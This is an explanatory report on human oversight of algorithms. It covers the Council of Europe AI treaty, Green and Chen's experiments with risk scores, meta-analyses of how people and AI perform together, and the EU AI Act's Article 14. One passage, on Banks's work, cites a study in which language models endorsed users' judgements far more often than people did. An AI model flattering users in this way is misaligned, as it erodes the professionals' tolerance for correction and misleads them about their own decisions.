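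The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) praises the treaty's flexible principles but expects its exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit its effect. Private companies are not fully exempt, since a state may not ignore them. In practice the difference could be small, because a state that takes the second option never has to hold a company to the principle of oversight.

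Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's treatment of public and private actors makes sense only given where states negotiated it. Human-rights treaties mainly bind governments, which then decide how to regulate companies. This is a fair account of why the negotiators started from public authorities, but it does not show that this approach suits AI, since private companies build most of the advanced systems that governments use.

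States do not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty. Governments were unlikely to let other countries examine their intelligence services, so there might have been no treaty without these exclusions. But they leave out many uses of AI in which a loss of control could do the most damage, and they give governments a reason to describe other projects as security measures. One country might classify a city's face-recognition cameras as a security measure even if another treats them as ordinary policing.

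The Convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most laboratory work poses no such danger, but the exception matters for systems that can act on the outside world during a test. Applying it requires someone to recognise the danger before the test starts.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

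The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only party to have done so that autumn. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from countries that are.

Signatures have been easier to get, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database lists 15 member states as signatories, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. It also lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have made declarations on private companies, so the other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs.

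*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, discusses why governments sign the treaty but do not ratify it. One routine reason is that ratification may require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic laws. Another is that entry into force would start the work of the Conference of the Parties, where the states would jointly interpret the treaty and monitor how they carry it out. The Conference is not a court and cannot punish anyone, but a government that has done little more than issue a two-page circular might be reluctant to explain that to the other states.

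Portfolio also reports the view of Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but for now it mostly lets governments express support for human rights in AI, which helps their reputations. Still, under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify. That rules out deliberately undermining the treaty, but it does not require a state to let the care home's nurses overrule their software.

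### Testing the argument for principles

There are three arguments for governing AI by principles. Technology changes faster than rules, so detailed rules soon go out of date. Regulators cannot foresee every way people might lose control of a system, so a list of forbidden failures will always be incomplete. And states that would not agree on detailed rules can still agree on aims.

There is some evidence that rules go out of date quickly when they describe a technology, and much more slowly when they describe what must happen to the people it affects. The OECD had to change its definition of AI in 2023, four years after adopting it, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. A law that listed the AI techniques of 2019 would have aged even worse. But the OECD's principles needed updating too, and the sentence on overriding a system was added only in 2024. The EU's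 restriction on solely automated decisions dates from 1995 and has survived the arrival of machine learning, largely because it refers to what a decision does to a person, whatever technology produces it. The word "solely" is a weakness in that rule, but it was one from the start.

Writing principles can be slow too. A Council of Europe committee finished its paper on the possible elements of a treaty in December 2021. The organisation adopted the treaty in May 2024, the same year the EU adopted its much more detailed AI Act. The treaty was still not in force in the autumn of 2026. Most of the delay since its adoption has come from ratification, which even a vaguely worded treaty needs.

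The second step is the strongest. The Convention's drafters accepted that AI would bring challenges that were "not yet foreseeable", which is one reason they covered a system's whole life, from design to retirement. No rule-maker in 2019 would have thought to forbid bed sensors from adapting to a restless man, but a duty to deal with "undesired behaviour" covers that case anyway.

This justifies relying on principles for failures nobody has seen yet, but it is a poor reason to rely on them for known failures. For years, Dutch officials received files without the reason for their selection, so they could not check that reason. Regulators now know about this problem and could require software to show the reason. Principles also have no effect until someone applies them. Discrimination was already unlawful when the Dutch tax authority put citizenship into its risk model, but the authority took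 years to check whom the model was selecting.

This is why Schuett and colleagues wanted close supervision to accompany principles. The international texts set out principles but don't provide a supervisor. The OECD committee writes a report every few years, and the Conference of the Parties, if it meets, will review what states do. Neither body can enter a company and ask for a demonstration that its AI system can be stopped.

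The third step depends on how much the states have actually agreed on. Getting 47 jurisdictions to endorse one text is an achievement, and a shared definition of AI makes it easier for countries to compare their laws. But the G20 "supports" the OECD's five principles and only "takes note" of its recommendations to governments, so its members were more willing to share aims than to commit to what they should do themselves. Norway and Ukraine accepted the same sentence on private companies but gave different answers when they had to say what it meant for them.

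A government that already has a data-protection law, a court that hears human-rights cases and some guidance for officials may be able to support all three texts without changing any of its procedures. Such agreement is easy to get because it requires so little, but it still has some value. Once a government has publicly accepted that people should be able to override a harmful system, a journalist or an opposition politician can ask how people would override a particular one, and the government can no longer reply that it never agreed to the principle.

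The argument supports using principles alongside rules, but not relying on principles alone. Its weakest point is the assumption that someone will apply the principles.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Critics of AI principles often compare them with medical ethics, which also rests on short, general ideas such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's choices. Those ideas have force in a hospital because doctors owe a duty to their patients, train among colleagues who share a view of good practice, and can be sued and lose their licence if they fall far below it.

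The engineer who builds a credit model has little of this. Her employer wants profitable loans, and Marta, the electrician whose application the bank's software refused, is not her client and will never meet her. The engineer usually needs no licence that could be taken away, and courts have decided few cases on what a careful developer would have done. If her company adopts "respect for human autonomy" as a principle, she may sincerely agree with it and still not know whether it requires her to change the cut-off score.

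The comparison makes medicine look slightly better than it is. Doctors have harmed patients despite excellent codes of ethics, and professional bodies have sometimes protected their members. The comparison also fits some uses of AI better than others, since a radiologist who relies on cancer software still has a licence and a duty to the patient. But the objection is correct about the developers and most of the businesses and public offices that buy their software.

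One reply is that principles prepare the way for binding law, which is partly true. The negotiators of the Convention took the OECD's Recommendation into account and copied its definition of an AI system, and the EU turned several of its experts' voluntary requirements into legal duties. In both cases, it took about five years to get from principles to an adopted law. People harmed by an AI system in the meantime get little help from the principles, and those who would rely on the Convention are still waiting for its protection. The reply also doesn't apply to countries where no law follows.

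Another reply is that technical standards and audits can supply what the profession lacks. A standard is a detailed description of good practice, often written by industry specialists. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports that on 14 October 2026 the EU officially listed its first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026. The standard describes how providers of high-risk systems can set up a quality management system, including how to monitor products after sale. Companies do not have to use it, but if they do, regulators presume that they meet the Act's quality management requirements.

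This gives the engineer something closer to a doctor's idea of normal practice. If the care home's software is a high-risk system, its provider could follow the standard, collect reports of missed visits from all its customers and notice that restless residents keep dropping off the list. An auditor could check whether it had done so. But a company can follow good procedures and still make a bad product. For example, it could run an orderly complaints process for software that nurses cannot overrule.

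The standard also has force only because of the AI Act, without which there would be nothing to be "presumed to comply" with. Audits have the same limitation. An early audit of the Dutch model would have helped families only if the tax authority had been obliged to act on the result. Standards and audits can define careful work and show whether a developer has done it. Sanctions like those a doctor faces have to come from legislation, and a duty to the person affected is still mostly missing.

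## Tests of whether people can oversee algorithms

Most of the laws and principles described so far rely on a person to notice when a system gets something wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared what governments ask of overseers with the results of tests of whether people can do it. He concluded that people mostly cannot, and that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable.

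### What 41 policies ask of overseers

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He found them by searching for recent laws on AI and privacy, reading academic and press coverage, and looking up the documentation for some American risk-assessment tools. Twenty-three of the documents are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten, which include manuals and court rulings, concern tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether a child is at risk of neglect. The sample includes the best-known laws, but it is not representative, because Green chose these tools for being controversial.

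Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen others require human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three common elements. The overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

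Green thinks that discretion often fails because of automation bias. An overseer may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or may follow its advice despite contrary evidence. He cites an evaluation of live face recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrule the risk scores they receive before a trial, but they frequently do so to detain people the tool recommends releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

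Green argues that the three elements of "meaningful" oversight don't help much either. Judges already have the power to disagree with an algorithm. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green says that the "vast majority" of research supports him, but he did not count the studies or pool their results. One study he cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Some of the overrides he criticises may also not have been mistakes. Courts often adopted risk scores to jail fewer people before trial, and a judge who detains more people may understand the score but disagree with the policy. The harsher treatment of Black defendants is much harder to defend.

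Green's second conclusion is about politics. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing offenders if they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about errors and bias.

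Requiring an overseer also gives managers someone to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the software had not failed. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have done better, but the chief and the vendors had decided that detectives should use such an error-prone tool.

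### Experiments with risk scores

Green had earlier run experiments with Yiling Chen, a computer scientist at Harvard, that show in more detail how overseers go wrong. Their paper *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes a test they ran in March 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In one part, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default.

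Each participant read 40 profiles of real cases and rated the risk in each from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten. A control group saw only the profiles. A second group also saw the predictions of a statistical model, which Green and Chen had built to resemble the ones in use. Four more groups tested possible improvements. One saw the model's prediction already filled in on the form. Another made a prediction first, then saw the model's and could revise their own. A third received an explanation of the model's prediction, and the fourth was told the true outcome after each case.

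Green and Chen scored each prediction by squaring its error and subtracting the result from one. A prediction of a 30 per cent risk scores 0.91 (1 − 0.3²) if the defendant causes no trouble and 0.51 (1 − 0.7²) if the defendant causes trouble.

| Who made the prediction | Score, defendants | Score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
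| People who predicted first, then saw the model's prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw the model's prediction and learned each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The model usually made people more accurate, but every group of people did worse than the model alone.

The differences look small partly because nobody could predict these outcomes well. About 32 per cent of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested again. Anyone who answered "30 per cent" all forty times would have scored about 0.78, the same as the best group of participants who had the model's help. Participants who worked alone scored the same as if they had answered "50 per cent" every time.

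Green and Chen set three standards, of which accuracy was the easiest to meet. They also wanted people to know how good their own predictions and the model's were, and to rely on the model more when it was right. No group could reliably judge the accuracy of its own predictions or the model's. Only the group that saw explanations in the loan cases relied more on the model when its predictions were better.

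The third standard was fairness, which they tested only on the defendants because the loan data did not record race. When the model predicted a higher risk than people did on their own, participants who saw its prediction without any of the improvements moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants, but only about an eighth of the way for white defendants. The model did not use race as an input, so a court that checked only the software would have missed this difference.

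Asking people to make their own prediction before seeing the model's was the most useful change. It gave the best scores in both settings and cut the racial gap in the model's influence by about four-fifths. Explanations did not improve accuracy, and telling people the outcomes made their predictions less accurate. An outcome is always yes or no, and many participants responded by predicting 0 or 100 per cent when 30 per cent would have been a better answer.

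The participants were lay people, not judges or loan officers. A more important limitation is that they had almost the same information as the model. The profiles contained the facts the model used, plus race and gender for the defendants. Tom, the loan officer in the earlier example, found out about Marta's hospital stay by telephoning her, which the participants had no way to do. Green and Chen tested whether people can improve on a model by reviewing the same data, which is the least promising kind of oversight but a common one because it is cheap.

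### When advice changes the decision and not just the prediction

A prediction is only part of a decision. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing his trial still has to decide whether that risk justifies keeping him in jail, where he may lose his job.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether risk scores affect this second step. They asked 2,140 lay participants to act as judges or as officials who award government home improvement loans. They measured both the risk people perceived and the decisions they made, which let them separate a change in someone's estimate from a change in how much risk that person would accept.

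The scores made the predictions more accurate but also changed the decisions. In the loan cases, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. In the court cases, they reacted more strongly as the perceived risk increased, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent.

Suppose an official normally lends to anyone whose risk of default she puts below 40 per cent. After a month with software that displays the risk in large type but gives no information about leaking roofs, she lends only when the risk is below 30 per cent. She now refuses a loan to an applicant whose risk she correctly puts at 35 per cent. A test of accuracy would detect no error, but the loan policy has changed although nobody voted to change it.

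Green and Chen accept that professionals might behave differently, though they cite evidence that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases as everyone else. Testing real officials is one way to find out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which an American judge received risk scores and a recommendation for a random selection of cases. The random selection allows a comparison of the judge's decisions with and without the advice.

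But such experiments cannot include every comparison that matters. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses interim data from the same court, notes that the algorithm never decided a case alone. That makes it difficult to tell whether the judge improved on the algorithm. The judge's choice also did not settle who went free, since a defendant required to post cash bail may be unable to raise the money. Laboratory experiments are less realistic but can answer such questions more directly.

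### Officials who follow the advice they already agree with

People can also defer to an algorithm selectively, following its advice when it confirms what they already believe. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* describes Madalina Busuioc's research on this "selective adherence". She and a co-author ran three experiments on it and on automation bias.

In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were given a prediction from an algorithm and others one from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias in this experiment or in the second, which had 904 participants. In the second, however, participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made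 no significant difference.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the cabinet resigned over false accusations of fraud. The officials may have been unusually careful as a result, so it is hard to say how they would have behaved in 2013, before the scandal broke.

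These results usefully correct Green by showing that people do not automatically defer to a machine. But they do not rule out excessive deference, because participants may have given too much weight to both the algorithm and the human expert, and comparing the two would not detect this. Selective adherence is also a serious problem for oversight, even without automation bias, because an official who questions advice about some ethnic groups more than others adds discrimination to a system that may not have had any.

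### When people and AI do better together

No single experiment can settle whether people improve on machines, because the answer varies with the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

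They report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

Which of these figures matters depends on whether the alternative is a person working alone or a system working alone. If a hospital will always have a radiologist read the scans, it should compare the radiologist's performance with and without the software, and the first figure is encouraging. If a tax office wants to add a reviewer to an automated system as a safeguard, it needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the system. The second figure is closer to that comparison, and gives the office reason not to assume an improvement.

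The averages combine very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In one task, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, while random guessing would give 50 per cent. In another task, participants classified pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. A likely explanation is that people who know a lot about a task also know when to ignore advice about it.

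The bird algorithm was wrong about 27 per cent of birds, yet it still helped people who were better at the task than it was. This also counts against Green's argument that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm so flawed that people would have to overrule it often. His argument makes more sense for the hotel reviews, where people could not tell good advice from bad.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better by 0.19. That gain could have been due to chance, because there were only 34 results for creation tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The loss in decision tasks is discouraging for oversight, which usually consists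 of decisions. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, which policies often recommend, made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For generative AI, which includes language models, the same researchers built a system of AI agents that automatically finds new studies, reads them and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the much smaller set of 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

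The pattern is more believable because it appeared again with almost entirely different studies and technology. The gap may not have grown, because the margins of error of the two estimates overlap a good deal. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but that does not show that explanations help people correct the AI.

AI agents may have misread some papers, and the authors checked only 30 at each stage themselves. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested are probably older than the ones people use now. The experiments also vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any particular office.

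### How a reviewer can add more errors than she removes

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 1,000 claims, and the software gets 900 of them right. Anna reviews every decision. She corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes, but she also overturns 72 of the correct decisions (8 per cent). That leaves 132 mistakes, 60 that she missed and 72 that she introduced, so her review lowers accuracy from 90 per cent to 86.8 per cent.

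Anna improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than 40 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 4.4 per cent. This gets harder as the software improves. If it made only ten mistakes and she caught four of them, she could overturn no more than three of the 990 correct decisions and still improve accuracy. She would also get very little practice at recognising mistakes, since only one decision in every hundred would be wrong.

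Green cites an old observation that an organisation usually buys an automated system because it does the job better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check the system's work.

The office's records could easily mislead its managers. Anna's 112 changed decisions would look like the work of a conscientious reviewer, though only 40 of the changes were right. European guidance on Article 22 may even reward frequent changes, because regulators treat a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. An office that wanted to prove its reviews were genuine could encourage Anna to overrule the software more often, and more people would get the wrong decision.

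Anna might do better if she reviewed fewer claims. Suppose the software flags 200 claims as doubtful, including 60 of its 100 mistakes, and she reviews only those. If she is as accurate as before, she catches 24 mistakes and overturns about 11 of the 140 correct decisions. That leaves 87 mistakes, compared with 100 if nobody reviewed anything and 132 if she reviewed everything. This works only if the software is good at flagging the claims it is likely to get wrong.

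Some evidence supports dividing the work in this way. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their results were positive but could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than those without. They warn that this is a correlation, which other features of those experiments might explain.

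Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight. If the 40 mistakes Anna catches would have left families without money for food, and the 72 she makes each overpay somebody by €10, the office should keep her. Someone who saw only the accuracy results would conclude the opposite. The office needs to know which mistakes she catches, as well as how many, before it decides.

### Proposals for better oversight

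Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. He does not want governments to let algorithms run without humans.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report. The agency must show that the algorithm does not cross a red line, such as face recognition by the police, which Green would ban no matter how accurate it became. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

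The agency must also provide evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing lay people first, because that is quick and cheap, then testing the officials who will use the system and monitoring those officials after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the plan. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

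This would have helped in the Dutch case. The tax authority would have had to show that officials who were given a claimant's number, but not the reason for the selection, could tell a suspicious claim from an innocent one. It is hard to see how any experiment could have shown that. The report would also have disclosed that the model used citizenship.

Public approval is a weaker protection. Dutch politicians were worried about benefit fraud in 2013, and an elected body might well have approved a model that mostly burdened foreigners, many of whom could not vote in national elections. The proposal is also expensive for a small town that wants to buy one piece of software. The town could use another town's evidence, but Green notes that officials' reactions to an algorithm depend on local details.

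Green has not tested his proposal as a whole. His experiments with Chen provide reasonable evidence for one component, that researchers can discover problems with overseers before a system goes live. There is no comparable evidence that agencies that go through both stages make better decisions than those that don't.

Hardoon (2026), a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, complains in *The 'human exception' in AI governance* that regulators demand transcripts and kill switches for AI agents but assume that the people who watch them are reliable. He wants organisations to measure people and agents by the same standards, with bias audits and real-time fatigue monitoring for the people.

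He is right that an office has to measure Anna's work to know whether she helps. It could do this fairly gently, by adding some claims with known answers to her work. Constant monitoring is more likely to backfire. A reviewer who knows that her manager examines every override may decide that it is safer to agree with the software, since she can blame it later.

Other proposals concentrate on the conditions in which overseers work. The EDPS's requirements, such as the power to override without fear of repercussions, are necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. Participants in the experiments on risk scores could choose any number they liked, faced no repercussions and in some groups received explanations, but they still could not tell when the model was wrong.

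*The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* argues that people can oversee a system only to the extent that they perceive, understand and can predict how it processes information. These conditions depend on the overseer's mental state, so a software feature cannot guarantee them. The paper calls for research into when people meet these conditions but reports no experiment of its own.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that all of this work focuses too much on one person and one machine. In her view, expertise comes from working with other people, so the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect.

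AI can weaken the first set. A doctor who is unsure about a patient might once have asked a colleague, who might have told her she was wrong. She is less likely to ask if a language model has given her a confident answer. The model may also flatter her more than a colleague would. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. A professional who gets used to this may lose some of the tolerance for criticism that she needs to learn from her mistakes.

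Contact with developers also matters because only the people who build the system can stop it from repeating a mistake. If Anna notices that the software keeps rejecting people who are paid weekly, she can correct the claims she reviews one at a time, but a developer has to act on her report to fix the software for all claims.

Banks offers no experiment to test this theory, but the theory does point to a gap in the evidence, because the participants in Green and Chen's studies worked alone at a screen. Researchers could test part of the theory fairly easily by giving one group of reviewers an hour a week to discuss difficult cases with colleagues, giving another group an extra hour a week for their files, and comparing how many mistakes each group finds. If discussion made no difference, that would be evidence against the theory.

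So far, researchers have mostly tested small changes to the screen or the procedure, such as showing explanations or asking people to make their own prediction first. The more ambitious proposals, which would change who approves a system or how overseers work with other people, are plausible but largely untested.

### Accountability and dignity

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* gives human agency and accountability as two reasons why people still make many important decisions, even where algorithms might do better. Others want a person involved to protect the dignity of whoever the decision is about. The experiments described here measure how often people are right or how they weigh risk, so they cannot show whether oversight preserves agency, accountability or dignity.

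Oversight provides accountability only if someone has to answer for a decision and can put it right. A reviewer who never improves the software's accuracy might still be useful if she signs her name, gives reasons and has to defend them in court. However, Green argues that oversight often makes accountability worse, because it shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. The Detroit arrest supports him, but it is only one case. Researchers could check many more by looking at who faced consequences after a system failed, and whether those people could have prevented the failure.

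Dignity is harder to measure, but it can be done. Green cites studies in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. These are perceptions, and a polite official can make an unfair process feel fair. But part of the case for Article 22 was that being heard matters even when it doesn't change the result.

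These aims require a different kind of overseer from the one in most experiments. Anna checks outputs without meeting or hearing from claimants, so the main reason to employ her is her accuracy. If the office wants claimants to be heard, it should let her phone them, give her far fewer files, and let her consider things the software has no field for. This might also make her more accurate, because she would have information that the software lacks.

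## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act will require anyone who sells a high-risk AI system in the EU to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Five years before the EU adopted the Act, its experts recommended human oversight in voluntary guidelines. The EU has postponed the legal duty until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

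The duty deals with several weaknesses that researchers had found in human overseers, including automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. The duty is less certain to improve decisions, because a company can make oversight possible without showing that it works.

### Which systems the duty covers

The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few practices outright, such as some kinds of citizen scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026. The Act imposes almost no obligations for spam filters. Chatbots fall in between, since their providers mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

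Of the AI systems that the Act allows companies to sell, high-risk systems have the most obligations. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, for which EU law requires a third-party assessment, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

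The Dutch tax authority's risk model would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits. Robodebt probably would not, because the Act's definition of AI, like the one in the Council of Europe's treaty, leaves out such simple software.

A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can seldom rely on it.

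Adding a human overseer doesn't help such a company either. Arthur Cox explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a high-risk system must have human oversight, but having it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, even if nobody has used the system yet. This avoids the loophole that the word "solely" left in the GDPR.

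### From recommendation to law

In February 2020, ten months after the experts presented their guidelines, the Commission noted in its White Paper on AI that existing laws already reflected several of the seven requirements. But in many sectors, those laws did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By the time the EU adopted it in 2024, all but one of the requirements had become at least partly binding for high-risk systems.

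| Requirement in 2019 | What became binding | What the EU left to voluntary codes or other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight (Article 14) | Most of agency, meaning people's ability to make informed choices |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of the data used to build the system (Article 10) | Privacy, which the GDPR covers |
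| Transparency | Instructions for deployers (Article 13) and explanations for people affected (Article 86) | Very little |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10) | Inclusive design and diverse development teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Nothing specific | Almost all of it |
| Accountability | Documentation, logs and quality management (Articles 11, 12 and 17) | Compensation for people harmed |

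Recital 27 in the Act's preamble still lists all seven requirements and encourages developers to follow them where possible. Article 95 invites companies to sign voluntary codes of conduct on matters such as environmental sustainability.

The Act probably makes this division because it follows the model of product-safety law, in which a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. Before the first sale, an inspector can check whether a program has a stop function, but not whether it will make society better off. The EU also had less need to write new duties on privacy and discrimination, because existing laws already covered both.

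In the 2021 proposal, only the preamble, which creates no duties, said that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The final Act makes this an obligation for deployers. The proposal also called for overseers to "fully understand" what a system can and cannot do, while the final version requires only that they "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. That change was sensible, because not even the developers fully understand a large neural network.

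### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Act's main oversight duty requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty is in the first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as it stood after the Omnibus.

People must be able to supervise the system for as long as it is in use. A company therefore cannot sell a system that nobody could supervise, even if it warns customers to be careful.

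Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, should expect some busy managers to read only the top ten.

Under the third paragraph, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, context and autonomy. The EU's experts had stopped using autonomy as a measure in 2019, so the provision partly restores their first draft. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

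In Green and Chen's experiments, the most useful change was having people make their own prediction before they saw the model's. A provider could build this in by hiding the score until the user enters a judgement. It could instead write in the manual that users should form their own view first, which takes almost no effort but is easy to ignore. The Act mentions built-in measures "when technically feasible", but it allows "either one or both" of built-in measures and measures left to the user, so a provider could argue that the manual is enough.

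The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. She must be able to understand the system's limits well enough to notice when something is wrong, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output "in any particular situation". Even with good software, a bank takes that last ability away if it forbids its loan officer to approve anyone with a score below 60.

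The person overseeing the system must also be able to stop it and leave it in a safe state. If software controls the pumps in a city's water network, a button that turns off every pump could cut off the hospitals. A safer design would keep the pumps running at a fixed rate until an engineer takes over.

The strangest item on the list is that the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. A provider can display a warning about it, but users soon learn to click past warnings, and even someone who remembers the warning may defer to the machine. Measuring how much people rely on wrong outputs would be more useful, but this paragraph of the Act does not require providers to do so.

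*Recital 73*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, reproduces the passage in the preamble that explains Article 14. It adds that some systems should have built-in limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", which is the part most relevant to AI agents. But this applies only "where appropriate", and a recital helps courts interpret a duty but does not create one.

### Two people to check a face

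The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match a fan to someone on a list of banned hooligans, and two stewards check the match. If each steward accepts one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false match in 25. If they look at the same blurred photograph, or the second knows that the first said yes, the rate could be much closer to one in five. The word "separately" is therefore the most valuable part of the rule. Recital 73 weakens it a little by allowing one of the two people to be the system's operator.

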